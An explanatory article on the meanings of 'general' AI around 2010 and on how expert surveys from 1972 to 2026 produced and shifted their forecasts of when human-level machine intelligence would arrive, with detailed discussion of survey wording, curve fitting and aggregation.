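# How research agendas and timelines for general AI changed from 2010 to 2022

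## What narrow and general AI meant around 2010

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, means a computer system that can learn and perform about the full range of human cognitive tasks. Narrow AI means a system built or trained for one task or a small class of tasks. In 2010 the AI systems in use were narrow, and most researchers thought general AI was decades away. Over the next twelve years, forecasts and research changed, and governments began writing rules for AI and had to decide which systems to cover. All three depend on what people meant by "general", and in 2010 they used the word in several ways.

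### Deep Blue and Watson

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Its builders, among them Hoane and Hsu (2001), credited its success to a purpose-built chess chip, heavy parallel computing, extensions to the search, a complex formula for judging positions and a database of grandmaster games. The core method was decades old. *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (Korf, 1997) describes how the program searched ahead through moves and replies and scored the positions it reached, about 200 million a second. It then played the move that left it best off against the strongest reply.

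Nearly every item on the builders' list is about chess. If the knight moved differently, the scoring formula and the database would both be wrong, and Deep Blue could not correct them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compares Deep Blue with Kasparov, who would still be a formidable player under altered rules, while the machine would be useless until people reworked it.

Watson is a harder case, because its task looked broad. IBM built it to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz whose clues range over history, science, films and puns, and in February 2011 it beat the show's two best-known champions. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* gives the final scores as $77,147 for Watson and $24,000 and $21,600 for the humans. According to *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), Watson took a clue as text, searched a stored library for several hundred candidate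 answers, and cut these to about a hundred. More than fifty scoring programs then weighed the evidence for each. One compared dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, it ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and kept Cervantes. A final model, which the team had trained on old clues, turned the scores into a confidence level, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if that level was high enough.

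Watson could do very little outside that routine. IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound, and clues that the host had to explain aloud. Watson also could not hear, and on the first night it repeated Ken Jennings's wrong answer, "1920s". An IBM executive told the Los Angeles Times, in *IBM's Watson on Jeopardy* (2011), that the machine took its input only from the question board. David Ferrucci, who led the project, said in PBS's *Smartest Machine* (2011) that his team had deliberately left out speech recognition because its errors would have made it harder to test question answering. He also expected Watson to have trouble with "how" and "why" questions that need deeper reasoning.

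In 2008, Ferrucci and colleagues tested whether Watson could be moved to a new task, using questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a standard test for question-answering systems. Watson's underlying software answered about 35 percent correctly without changes. The engineers then spent a few weeks adding components tuned to the TREC questions and retraining the ranking model, and accuracy passed 60 percent. This is good evidence that the design was reusable, but people did the adapting, and the new task was still answering short factual questions.

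### Where the term AGI came from

Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a warning about arms races. Gubrud described advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. These systems did not have to work like a brain or be conscious.

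The phrase spread from a book that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002, about machines with broad abilities at or above the human level. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. According to Goertzel in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he used it for the book and then more widely. He learned of Gubrud's paper only years later.

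The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using the term "strong AI" for much the same thing as general AI. Goertzel objected to the term for two reasons. Its opposite was "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built a program as good at chess as Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" to mean something else.

The other use comes from the philosopher John Searle. His *Minds, brains, and programs* used "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the claim that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. Searle rejected strong AI. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, his argument rests on the premises that brains cause minds and that rules for handling symbols are not enough to give the symbols meaning. If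 he was right, a machine could do every job a person does without understanding any of it, so AGI in Gubrud's sense could be running factories even though strong AI in Searle's sense was false. Forecasts of general AI are about what machines can do, and the newer term, AGI, kept the question of whether machines have minds out of them.

Not everyone in the field liked the change. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to return the field to its original goal after projects like Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that separated researchers doing meaningful work from everyone else. She adds that some of the supposedly trivial work, including game playing, later helped the field.

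### Three meanings of "general"

People who called a system general could have had any of these in mind:

- *Breadth*: the system performs many different tasks.
- *Learning*: the system can pick up tasks for which nobody prepared it.
- *Human-level performance*: the system does its tasks as well as a person does.

Gubrud's definition combines breadth, the ability to learn and the level of performance, as does most talk of AGI, but a system can have some of these without the others. A thousand separate programs behind one menu would cover many tasks but learn nothing. A crude learning program might learn dozens of simple games and play most of them badly. Deep Blue was better than any human at chess and could do nothing else. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading performance and generality separately, though Scientific American notes that they did not say how many tasks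 a system must manage before it stops being narrow.

### An attempt at an exact definition

Legg and his co-author Marcus Hutter tried to make the idea precise. They took informal definitions of intelligence from experts, mostly psychologists, and summarized their common features as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

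An agent, in their scheme, is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds, each time with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent is supposed to collect as much reward as it can, and it has to find out for itself what earns reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. With biased coins it may not be, and a good agent will notice this after a few rounds and change its guess. The agent's score, its "universal intelligence", is

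$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the odds of each action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, such as the coin game or chess.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, including whatever it earns or misses while it is still learning.
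- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

The environments are weighted because $E$ is infinite, and nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. For example, a test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 expects the answer 10, although there is a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

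Deep Blue scores poorly on Legg and Hutter's measure. It earns a high reward in chess but little in other environments, and chess has a small weight because it is fairly complex. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below an almost trivial program that records its observations, actions and rewards in a table, then takes the best action it knows nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. They did not know where a human would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and Legg and Hutter thought it possible that some learning algorithms would score about as well as people.

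The formula captures breadth by summing over environments, and it captures learning because the agent starts without knowing which environment it is in. Legg and Hutter deliberately left out human-level performance. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, and they wanted an absolute scale for machines that might differ from one another by many orders of magnitude.

Nobody can compute the score, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to build a practical test from the definition, but the test can only estimate the score. A deeper objection concerns the weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance over a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The ranking depends on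 the weights, and if nearly all the weight were on chess, Deep Blue would rank first. Program length also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, and a small number for any reasonable language. But the weight depends exponentially on program length, so a shift of twenty bits would change a weight by a factor of about a million. The definition shows that generality can be stated exactly, but it doesn't settle which environments ought to count.

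### A chess program, a speech recogniser and a child

A chess program is easy to classify as narrow AI. It plays at or above human level but can do nothing else, and Deep Blue could not learn another game.

A speech recogniser is a less obvious case. Suppose a company sells one program to hospitals for dictation, to banks for telephone menus and to broadcasters for subtitles. The program does the same task for each customer, turning sound into text, and only the uses of the text differ. It can learn a little. Ferrucci's team trained a recogniser on the quiz host's voice before deciding to do without one. But recognising a new voice is still the same task, and training on more voices would not have taught the program to answer the quiz's clues. Lawmakers later dealt with this kind of case in drafts of the EU AI Act, which used "general-purpose AI system" for systems without one intended use,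 a different concept from AGI.

A six-year-old can learn a new board game in an afternoon, find her way around an unfamiliar kitchen and pick up a second language from her friends. She learns far better than any machine of 2010, but she could not hold down a single adult job. Any definition that requires adult performance across the economy therefore excludes her, and surveys of AI researchers came to use one of roughly that kind, "high-level machine intelligence". The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people. She points out that young children are quick and flexible learners and, for related reasons, poor long-term planners. This counts against treating generality as a single quantity that rises evenly, but less against the comparative claim that some systems are more general than others. Goertzel wanted only the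 comparative claim, and he too accepts that no real intelligence is totally general.

In 2010 it was reasonable to expect breadth, learning and human-level performance to arrive together, since people were the only example of general intelligence and adults have all three. Language models, and the broadly trained "foundation models" that grew out of them, would later have some of these traits without the others.

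### The field in 2010

Mainstream AI had long been divided into specialities such as computer vision, speech, language processing, planning, robotics and machine learning. Korf observed in 1997 that these had their own conferences and journals, and that many of their researchers no longer thought of themselves as AI researchers. IBM stated on its web pages that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf thought the term had acquired a bad reputation after decades of broken promises.

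The group that pursued generality directly was tiny by comparison. In *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks counted one annual conference, held since 2008 with about 20 papers a year, and one journal, which had published 47 papers since 2009. Computer vision alone had thousands of researchers, at least four major conferences a year and half a dozen major journals, one of which had published 2,080 articles. Brooks, a critic of the AGI label, judged the group's papers to be mostly theory, far from any engineering. His larger complaint was that the label misled outsiders, because general intelligence had always been the goal of the whole field. That goal probably did draw people into AI, but Korf's account suggests that by the late 1990s many of them no longer saw their own work as pursuing it.

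Progress was easier to measure in the specialities than in general AI. A team working on question answering could run its system on the TREC questions and see whether its score had improved. Nobody had a comparable test for generality, and Legg and Veness wrote in 2011 that without a more precise definition of intelligence, the search for general machines would lack reliable ways to measure progress. Estimates of how far off general AI was therefore relied mostly on people's opinions.

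## How a survey turns opinions into a date

Surveys were the most systematic way of collecting those opinions. Each respondent gives a few probabilities, and the organisers turn hundreds of such answers into a 50% year, the year by which the group as a whole gives even odds that machines will have reached some milestone. The organisers define the milestone, choose whom to ask, word the question, draw a curve through each person's answers and combine the curves, and some of these choices move the date by decades.

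### Defining the milestone

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" because it would have tied the questionnaire to one camp. Instead they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. They later thought they should have specified whether "most" referred to the majority of professions or to the professions most people work in. One expert replied that they didn't know what a typical human was.

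*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) kept the name for its 2016 survey but used a stricter definition, under which unaided machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) used the same definition for surveys in 2022 and 2023. Respondents had to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They also had to judge whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would use them, and assume that no major disruption would hold up science. The resulting date therefore doesn't forecast when workers will lose their jobs or account for wars and other disasters that might stop research.

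In a 2019 survey, published as *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) lowered the threshold to just over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, taken from O*NET, a dataset of what people do in current occupations. In a 2018 survey, published as *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) had asked separately about many narrow systems that together cover the work and about one broadly capable system that does all of it.

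| Survey | Machines | Share of human work | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | One | "Most" professions | As good as a typical human |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 (repeated in 2022 and 2023) | Any number | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | Any number | 50, 90 or 99 percent of paid tasks | As good as a typical human |
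| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | One | 90 or 99 percent of paid tasks | As good as a typical human |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Any number | Over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median paid worker |

A large enough collection of narrow programs could satisfy the 2016 or the 2019 definition without any one machine being general. In the 2018 survey, forecasts depended less on whether the systems were narrow or broad than on the share of tasks they had to do. The median respondent gave even odds that narrow systems could do 90 percent of tasks within 25 years, and that a single broad system could do so within 32.5 years. For 99 percent of tasks, both medians were 50 years.

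When Zhang and colleagues analysed both surveys in the same way, the 2019 wording gave a 50% year of 2060 and the stricter 2016 wording gave 2058, even though an easier milestone should produce an earlier date. Researchers may have become more cautious in the meantime, or they may have paid little attention to the exact wording. The team also asked 49 of the 2016 respondents the old question again, and their 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076. This is consistent with growing caution, but the change was not statistically significant.

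### Whom to ask, and how

Müller and Bostrom sent their survey to attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. For the 2016 survey, Grace's team wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, which gave the organisers less room to decide who counts as an expert. Researchers who publish at these conferences know the technology, but few have any training in forecasting.

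Each respondent then gives three pairs of a probability and a year. In the fixed-probability format, the organisers ask how many years it will take until the chance of HLMI is 10, 50 and 90 percent. In the fixed-year format, they ask how likely HLMI is within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 40. Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities, as did Gruetzemacher's team. The other surveys randomly assigned people to one of the two formats.

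Three points do not show what someone thinks about the years in between, so most of the teams fit a gamma curve to them:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1} e^{-x}\, dx$$

- $F(t)$ is the probability that the milestone arrives within $t$ years.
- $\theta$, the scale, stretches the curve along the time axis. Doubling it doubles every date.
- $k$, the shape, sets how the chance builds up. With $k = 1$, arrival is equally likely in every year that begins without it. With a larger $k$, the early years are nearly safe and the chance rises later.
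- $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1.

A computer adjusts $k$ and $\theta$ until the squared distances between the curve and the three answers are as small as possible. The choice of a gamma curve in particular seems to matter little. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that more flexible curves had a minimal effect on the result. (AI Impacts is the research group where Grace works.)

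Every gamma curve eventually rises to 100 percent, so it can't represent the view that the milestone may never arrive. In the 2012–13 survey, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never" for the 90 percent date, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. Gruetzemacher's team also dropped answers of more than 5,000 years. Leaving out the most sceptical people makes the group look more optimistic than it is. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues kept the sceptics in by entering "never" as 100 million years, but they discarded 555 answers in which the probability fell over time, which is logically impossible.

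### Combining the curves

Grace's team combines the curves by taking the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each future year. The 50% year is the year when this mean reaches 50%.

An example with three respondents shows what averaging does. Suppose that their 50% years are 10, 40 and 160 years away, and call them the optimist, the moderate and the sceptic. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every curve have shape 1. A person whose 50% year is $m$ years away then gives a probability of $1 - 2^{-t/m}$ for arrival within $t$ years, and the average of the three is

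$$\bar{F}(t) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\left(2^{-t/10} + 2^{-t/40} + 2^{-t/160}\right)$$

| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1.5 | 10 | 33 |
| Moderate | 6.1 | 40 | 133 |
| Sceptic | 24 | 160 | 532 |
| Averaged curve | 3.6 | 35 | 284 |

The averaged curve reaches 50 percent close to the moderate's date, but it reaches 10 percent much sooner than the moderate's curve does. After 3.6 years the optimist's probability is 22 percent, the moderate's is 6 percent and the sceptic's is under 2 percent. Their mean is 10 percent, and about three quarters of it comes from the optimist. If the sceptic's 50 percent date moved from 160 years away to 1,600, the group's 10 percent date would move only from 3.6 years away to 3.8. If the optimist's 50 percent date moved from 10 years away to 20 instead, the group's 10 percent date would move to 5.7 years away. The sceptic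 has most of the influence over the group's 90 percent date, which is 284 years away.

For their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues switched to a method that ignores the extremes. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers as before, took the median shape and, separately, the median scale, and drew one curve from those two numbers. In the example, every shape is 1 and the median scale is the moderate's, so the combined curve is the same as the moderate's, with dates of 6.1, 40 and 133 years. It would be the same whether the optimist answered 10 years or 10 days. In a real survey, the median shape and the median scale may come from different people, and the combined curve may match nobody's.

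When the team applied the median method to the same 2016 answers, the 10% date moved from 2025 to 2032 and the 50% date from 2061 to 2058. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this method gives more accurate forecasts, and note that outliers affect it less. They also warn that it makes the curve steeper, partly because a gamma curve has to reach 100 percent. Adamczewski found that taking medians instead of means had a large effect on the combined curve, but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

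The better method depends partly on what the date is for. The median is better for finding out what a typical researcher thinks. Someone preparing for an early arrival has a reason to prefer the average, because the optimists may be right and the median ignores how early their dates are. But the 10% date from an averaged curve is not the date at which a typical respondent sees a 10% chance.

Müller and Bostrom reported the median of the years that people gave, without fitting curves. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040. The mean was 2081, because an answer can be thousands of years later than the median but only a few decades earlier.

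### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Answers to the two question formats are points on the same curve. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 30 years should give the same information in either format, but respondents as a group do not. In 2023, the combined answers of people given fixed years implied a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 34 years, while those of people given fixed probabilities implied a 50 percent chance within 17 years. Since Grace and colleagues assigned the formats at random, the difference almost certainly comes from the questions, not the people.

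The raw answers of the 49 people whom Zhang's team contacted twice give a sense of the effect, though the groups are small. In 2016, 22 of them answered fixed-year questions, and their median probability for HLMI within 40 years was 22 percent. The other 27 answered fixed-probability questions, and their median date for a 50 percent chance was 47 years away. The fixed-year format also has a weakness, because a person who gives 22 percent for the last year on the form has not said when the chance will reach 50 percent, so that date comes from the gamma curve.

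Zhang and colleagues report that fixed probabilities made timelines 57 percent shorter in the main 2019 sample. That figure comes from a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a reduction of about 43 percent. They say the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of variables they tested, but the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys all found a difference in the same direction.

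Nobody has established why this happens. One plausible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90 percent implies that it will, while asking about the next ten years encourages people to give a low probability. Forecasting research has not settled which format is more accurate either, so Grace's team averages the two, which gave 24 years in 2023. Müller and Bostrom used only the format that produces earlier dates, and their definition of HLMI was also easier to meet. Part of the gap between their 2040 and the later dates around 2060 may therefore not reflect a difference in researchers' opinions.

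### Every task or every occupation

A change of wording had an even larger effect. Grace's team asked some respondents about "full automation of labor" (FAOL) instead of HLMI. FAOL is reached when unaided machines can perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% year for FAOL was more than sixty years later than the one for HLMI. In 2023, it was 2116 for FAOL and 2047 for HLMI.

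This is strange, because an occupation seems to consist of tasks. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out, machines that can do half of a lawyer's tasks may not replace the lawyer. But once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what work would keep the lawyer employed for another seventy years.

Grace and colleagues say that they do not know the reason for the gap, but the questions differed in several ways:

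- *The words.* "Task" may suggest something short and well defined, and "occupation" a whole job with its judgement and responsibility. Respondents may not think of a job as the sum of its tasks.
- *The order of questions.* Before they dated FAOL, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. They came to the FAOL question with a hard case in mind, and the people who answered about HLMI did not.
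- *The assumption about science.* Only the HLMI question told people to assume that no major disruption would interrupt research. People who answered about FAOL could allow for one, although this alone seems unlikely to add seventy years.

These differences all occurred together, so the survey results don't show how much each one mattered. Question order looks like a strong candidate for explaining the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, because the gap is much smaller for the 10% dates. In 2023 these were only ten years apart, 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. Considering a hard-to-automate job first would have this effect if it mainly made people less sure that the last few jobs would ever be automated.

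As a rougher check, respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they entered it. Grace's team then extended each person's rate of progress in a straight line. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But one area can reach human level long before machines can do every task, so this result only weakly supports the earlier date.

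A headline that AI researchers expect machines to outperform people by 2047 accurately reports the answer to one question, but it could just as justifiably have used the answer to another, 2116. Most respondents probably have no settled date and work one out when asked, so the wording strongly influences their answers. Changes over time are more trustworthy than the dates themselves if the wording and method stay the same, because a bias that affects every round equally does not create a trend.

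### Who answers

Most people invited to these surveys do not respond. The response rate was 31 percent in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 21 percent in 2016, 20 percent in 2019, 17 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023. Large surveys of specialists often have response rates no higher than these, but when 85 percent of a group does not respond, the answers are informative about the group's median only if the people who answered resemble those who did not.

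There is good reason to doubt that the people who answered the 2012–13 survey represented AI researchers as a whole. Of those invited from the general AI conferences, 65 percent answered, compared with 10 percent of the Greek association, so 72 of the 170 answers came from a group that Müller and Bostrom describe as committed to the pursuit of general AI. That group's 50% year was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most-cited authors. Gruetzemacher's team found the same pattern in 2018: people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two mainstream conferences. Müller and Bostrom also told recipients in their letter that the results would appear in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which may have attracted some and annoyed others.

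Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to fill in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". To check whether other sceptics had also stayed away, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not answered and pressed them by email. Three then answered: two expected HLMI earlier than their group had, and the third gave a 50% year between the group's median and its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that the missing answers would have given later dates, but they admit the sample was tiny. The 25 people who still refused are the most likely to share Dreyfus's view.

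Later organisers tried to keep opinions from affecting who took part. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Grace's team first offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, then offered the money to everyone after the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. Grace (2025) acknowledges in *FAQ* that recipients could still recognise the organisers' names or follow links to earlier surveys. She thinks AI safety researchers are probably over-represented but too few to matter much. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

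The team also looked up public information on 369 people who had answered in 2023 and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61 percent as common among those who answered as among those who did not, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to answer, but citation counts had no significant effect on HLMI dates. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly earlier than the rest, by 11 years, and people with such degrees were 84 percent as likely to answer as the average person invited. They made up about 39 percent of the HLMI sample, so a rough correction would make the 50% year about a year earlier. That change is much smaller than the 17-year gap between question formats or the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL.

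These checks cover only what a person's public record shows. A researcher who thinks the survey is foolish may have the same degree, employer and citation count as one who enjoys it. Grace mentions a very small informal poll in which such objections might have explained about a tenth of the refusals, although she doubts the true share is that high. People who objected only after seeing the questions are easier to count, because they would have left partway through. Of those who started the survey, 73 percent finished it in 2022 and 95 percent in 2023.

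## What the surveys found, from 2009 to 2026

Surveys of AI researchers between 2009 and 2019 put the year by which general AI had a 50% chance of arriving anywhere from 2035 to the 2070s, and the date did not come steadily closer over that period. It moved by about one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), which the group updated until 2024, lists 20 surveys, the first from 1972.

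### The polls before 2012

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom reprint his results as percentages: 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These numbers add up to 62, so they are almost certainly counts of people. If so, the middle answer was fifty years, or 2022, and only 18 people expected such a machine by 1992. AI Impacts notes that this conflicts with the common belief that early AI forecasts were wildly optimistic. The respondents may have been more cautious than usual, though, since Hubert Dreyfus published his attack on the field, *What Computers Can't Do*, in the same year.

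Later polls gave very different results depending on who was asked. In 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that launched AI research. The organisers asked when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said it would take more than fifty years and another 50 said it would never happen.

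Three years later, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on general AI. The respondents gave AI a 50% chance of passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a person) by 2040 and doing Nobel-level research by 2045. The Dartmouth milestone was harder to reach, but the audiences also differed, since most people who go to a conference on building general AI already think it is worth attempting.

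Anders Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed 35 people at a 2011 conference and got a 50% year of 2050, although many of those people belonged to the same circle as Baum's respondents. The earliest 50% year on AI Impacts' list, 2035, comes from Alexander Kruel's interviews with 37 people in 2011 and 2012. About half of them worked on general AI, and Kruel asked only about a machine roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

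### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13 was much larger, with responses from 170 of the 549 people invited. The median year given for a 50% chance was 2040, both overall and among people from the general AI conferences. It was 2048 for the philosophy and theory conference, and 2050 for both the Greek association and the most-cited authors. AI Impacts' list gives the most-cited authors' figures as 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Those are the paper's figures for all 170 respondents, so somebody probably copied the wrong row.

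The groups disagreed less about the near future. All four groups' median years for a 10 percent chance of HLMI fell between 2020 and 2024, while those for a 90 percent chance ranged from 2065 to 2093. Even the groups that gave later years for a 50 percent chance thought there was a small chance of HLMI within about a decade.

Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom had people tick the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. They could tick as many as they liked:

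| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine several mental abilities in one system) | 42.0% |
| Methods taken from computational models of the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) | 29.0% |
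| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

Language models later came from combining neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. Respondents had not dismissed any of these, but more of them chose the study of the human mind and brain. The groups mostly agreed, except about brain emulation, which 46 percent of the general AI group ticked and none of the most-cited authors did. Respondents' choices had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave. Müller and Bostrom had drawn up the list partly to make respondents think about what HLMI would require. They attached little importance to the particular options, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

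### Surveys of published researchers, 2016 to 2023

From 2016 the main surveys went to people who had published at large AI conferences. Grace and colleagues got 352 responses that year. The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50 percent chance within 45, which is 2061. (Oren Etzioni also polled AI researchers in 2016, but did not ask for a 50% year.)

The 2016 average combined very different regional forecasts. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, by 2046, while those who took it in North America gave it the same chance within 74 years, by 2090. The medians for the two countries with the most respondents were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Grace's team used place of study as a stand-in for where people came from, and many of the Asian graduates had since moved elsewhere.

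The size of the gap depended on the question. The two groups almost agreed on when machines would be able to replace truck drivers: 10.2 years for the Asian graduates and 10.6 for the North Americans. The figures were 10 and 20 years for retail salespeople, and 104 and 169 years for the full automation of labor. Neither seniority nor citation counts predicted people's HLMI dates. Later surveys, in 2019, 2022 and 2023, also found earlier dates among people who had studied in Asia. Nobody has explained the difference, but it means a survey's date depends partly on where its respondents studied.

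In 2017 Toby Walsh asked a broader range of specialists almost the same HLMI question. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among 200 AI researchers and 2065 among 101 roboticists. Grace and colleagues compare these with the median of 2057 in their own survey and conclude that machine-learning researchers are not unusual among experts. Walsh also asked 548 readers of an online article about a poker-playing program. Their median was 2039, more than twenty years earlier than the specialists'.

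Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected 164 completed questionnaires at three conferences in 2018. Respondents thought machines could already do 21.5 percent of the tasks people are paid for, and expected this to reach 60 percent within ten years. For a single system that can do 99 percent of paid tasks, other works give the survey's 50% year as either 2068 or 2074. The median answer was 50 years, which gives 2068. When the team fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves, they got 56.5 years, which gives 2074, the figure on AI Impacts' list. For a threshold of 90 percent, the date is around 2050.

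Zhang and colleagues based their 2019 forecasts on answers from 296 researchers and got a 50% year of 2060. AI Impacts lists it as 2059, perhaps because it combined the answers differently. Zhang and colleagues say the date varies slightly with the method.

The same kind of discrepancy affects the 2022 survey of 738 respondents. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the first report of the results, put HLMI 36.6 years away, rounded this to 37 and added it to 2022 to get 2059. The later journal article by Grace and colleagues also has 37 years but gives the date as 2060. This minor difference probably comes from rounding or the choice of starting point. In 2023 the team heard from 2,778 people, and the 50% year was 2047.

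The table gives the main results in order. The last row, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, uses a different milestone.

| Year | Survey | Who answered | 50% year | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | 67 computer scientists | 2022 (middle answer) | 50 |
| 2009 | Baum and colleagues | 21 people at a general AI conference | 2040 | 31 |
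| 2011 | Sandberg and Bostrom | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 people in four groups | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 352 machine-learning authors | 2061 | 45 |
| 2017 | Walsh | 200 AI researchers | 2061 | 44 |
| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 164 people at three AI conferences | 2068 or 2074 | 50 or 56 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 296 machine-learning authors | 2060 | 41 |
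| 2022 | Grace and colleagues | 738 machine-learning authors | 2060 | 37 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI authors | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | Experts on a standing panel | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

Müller and Bostrom mention an old observation that forecasts tend to put AI about 25 years away, no matter when they are made. These surveys do not fit it well, because the predicted wait ranges from 24 years to more than 50.

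### Why the date moved from 2040 to 2061

Between the 2012 and 2016 surveys, the year by which researchers gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving became 21 years later. Most or all of that change could have come from differences between the surveys rather than from researchers losing confidence.

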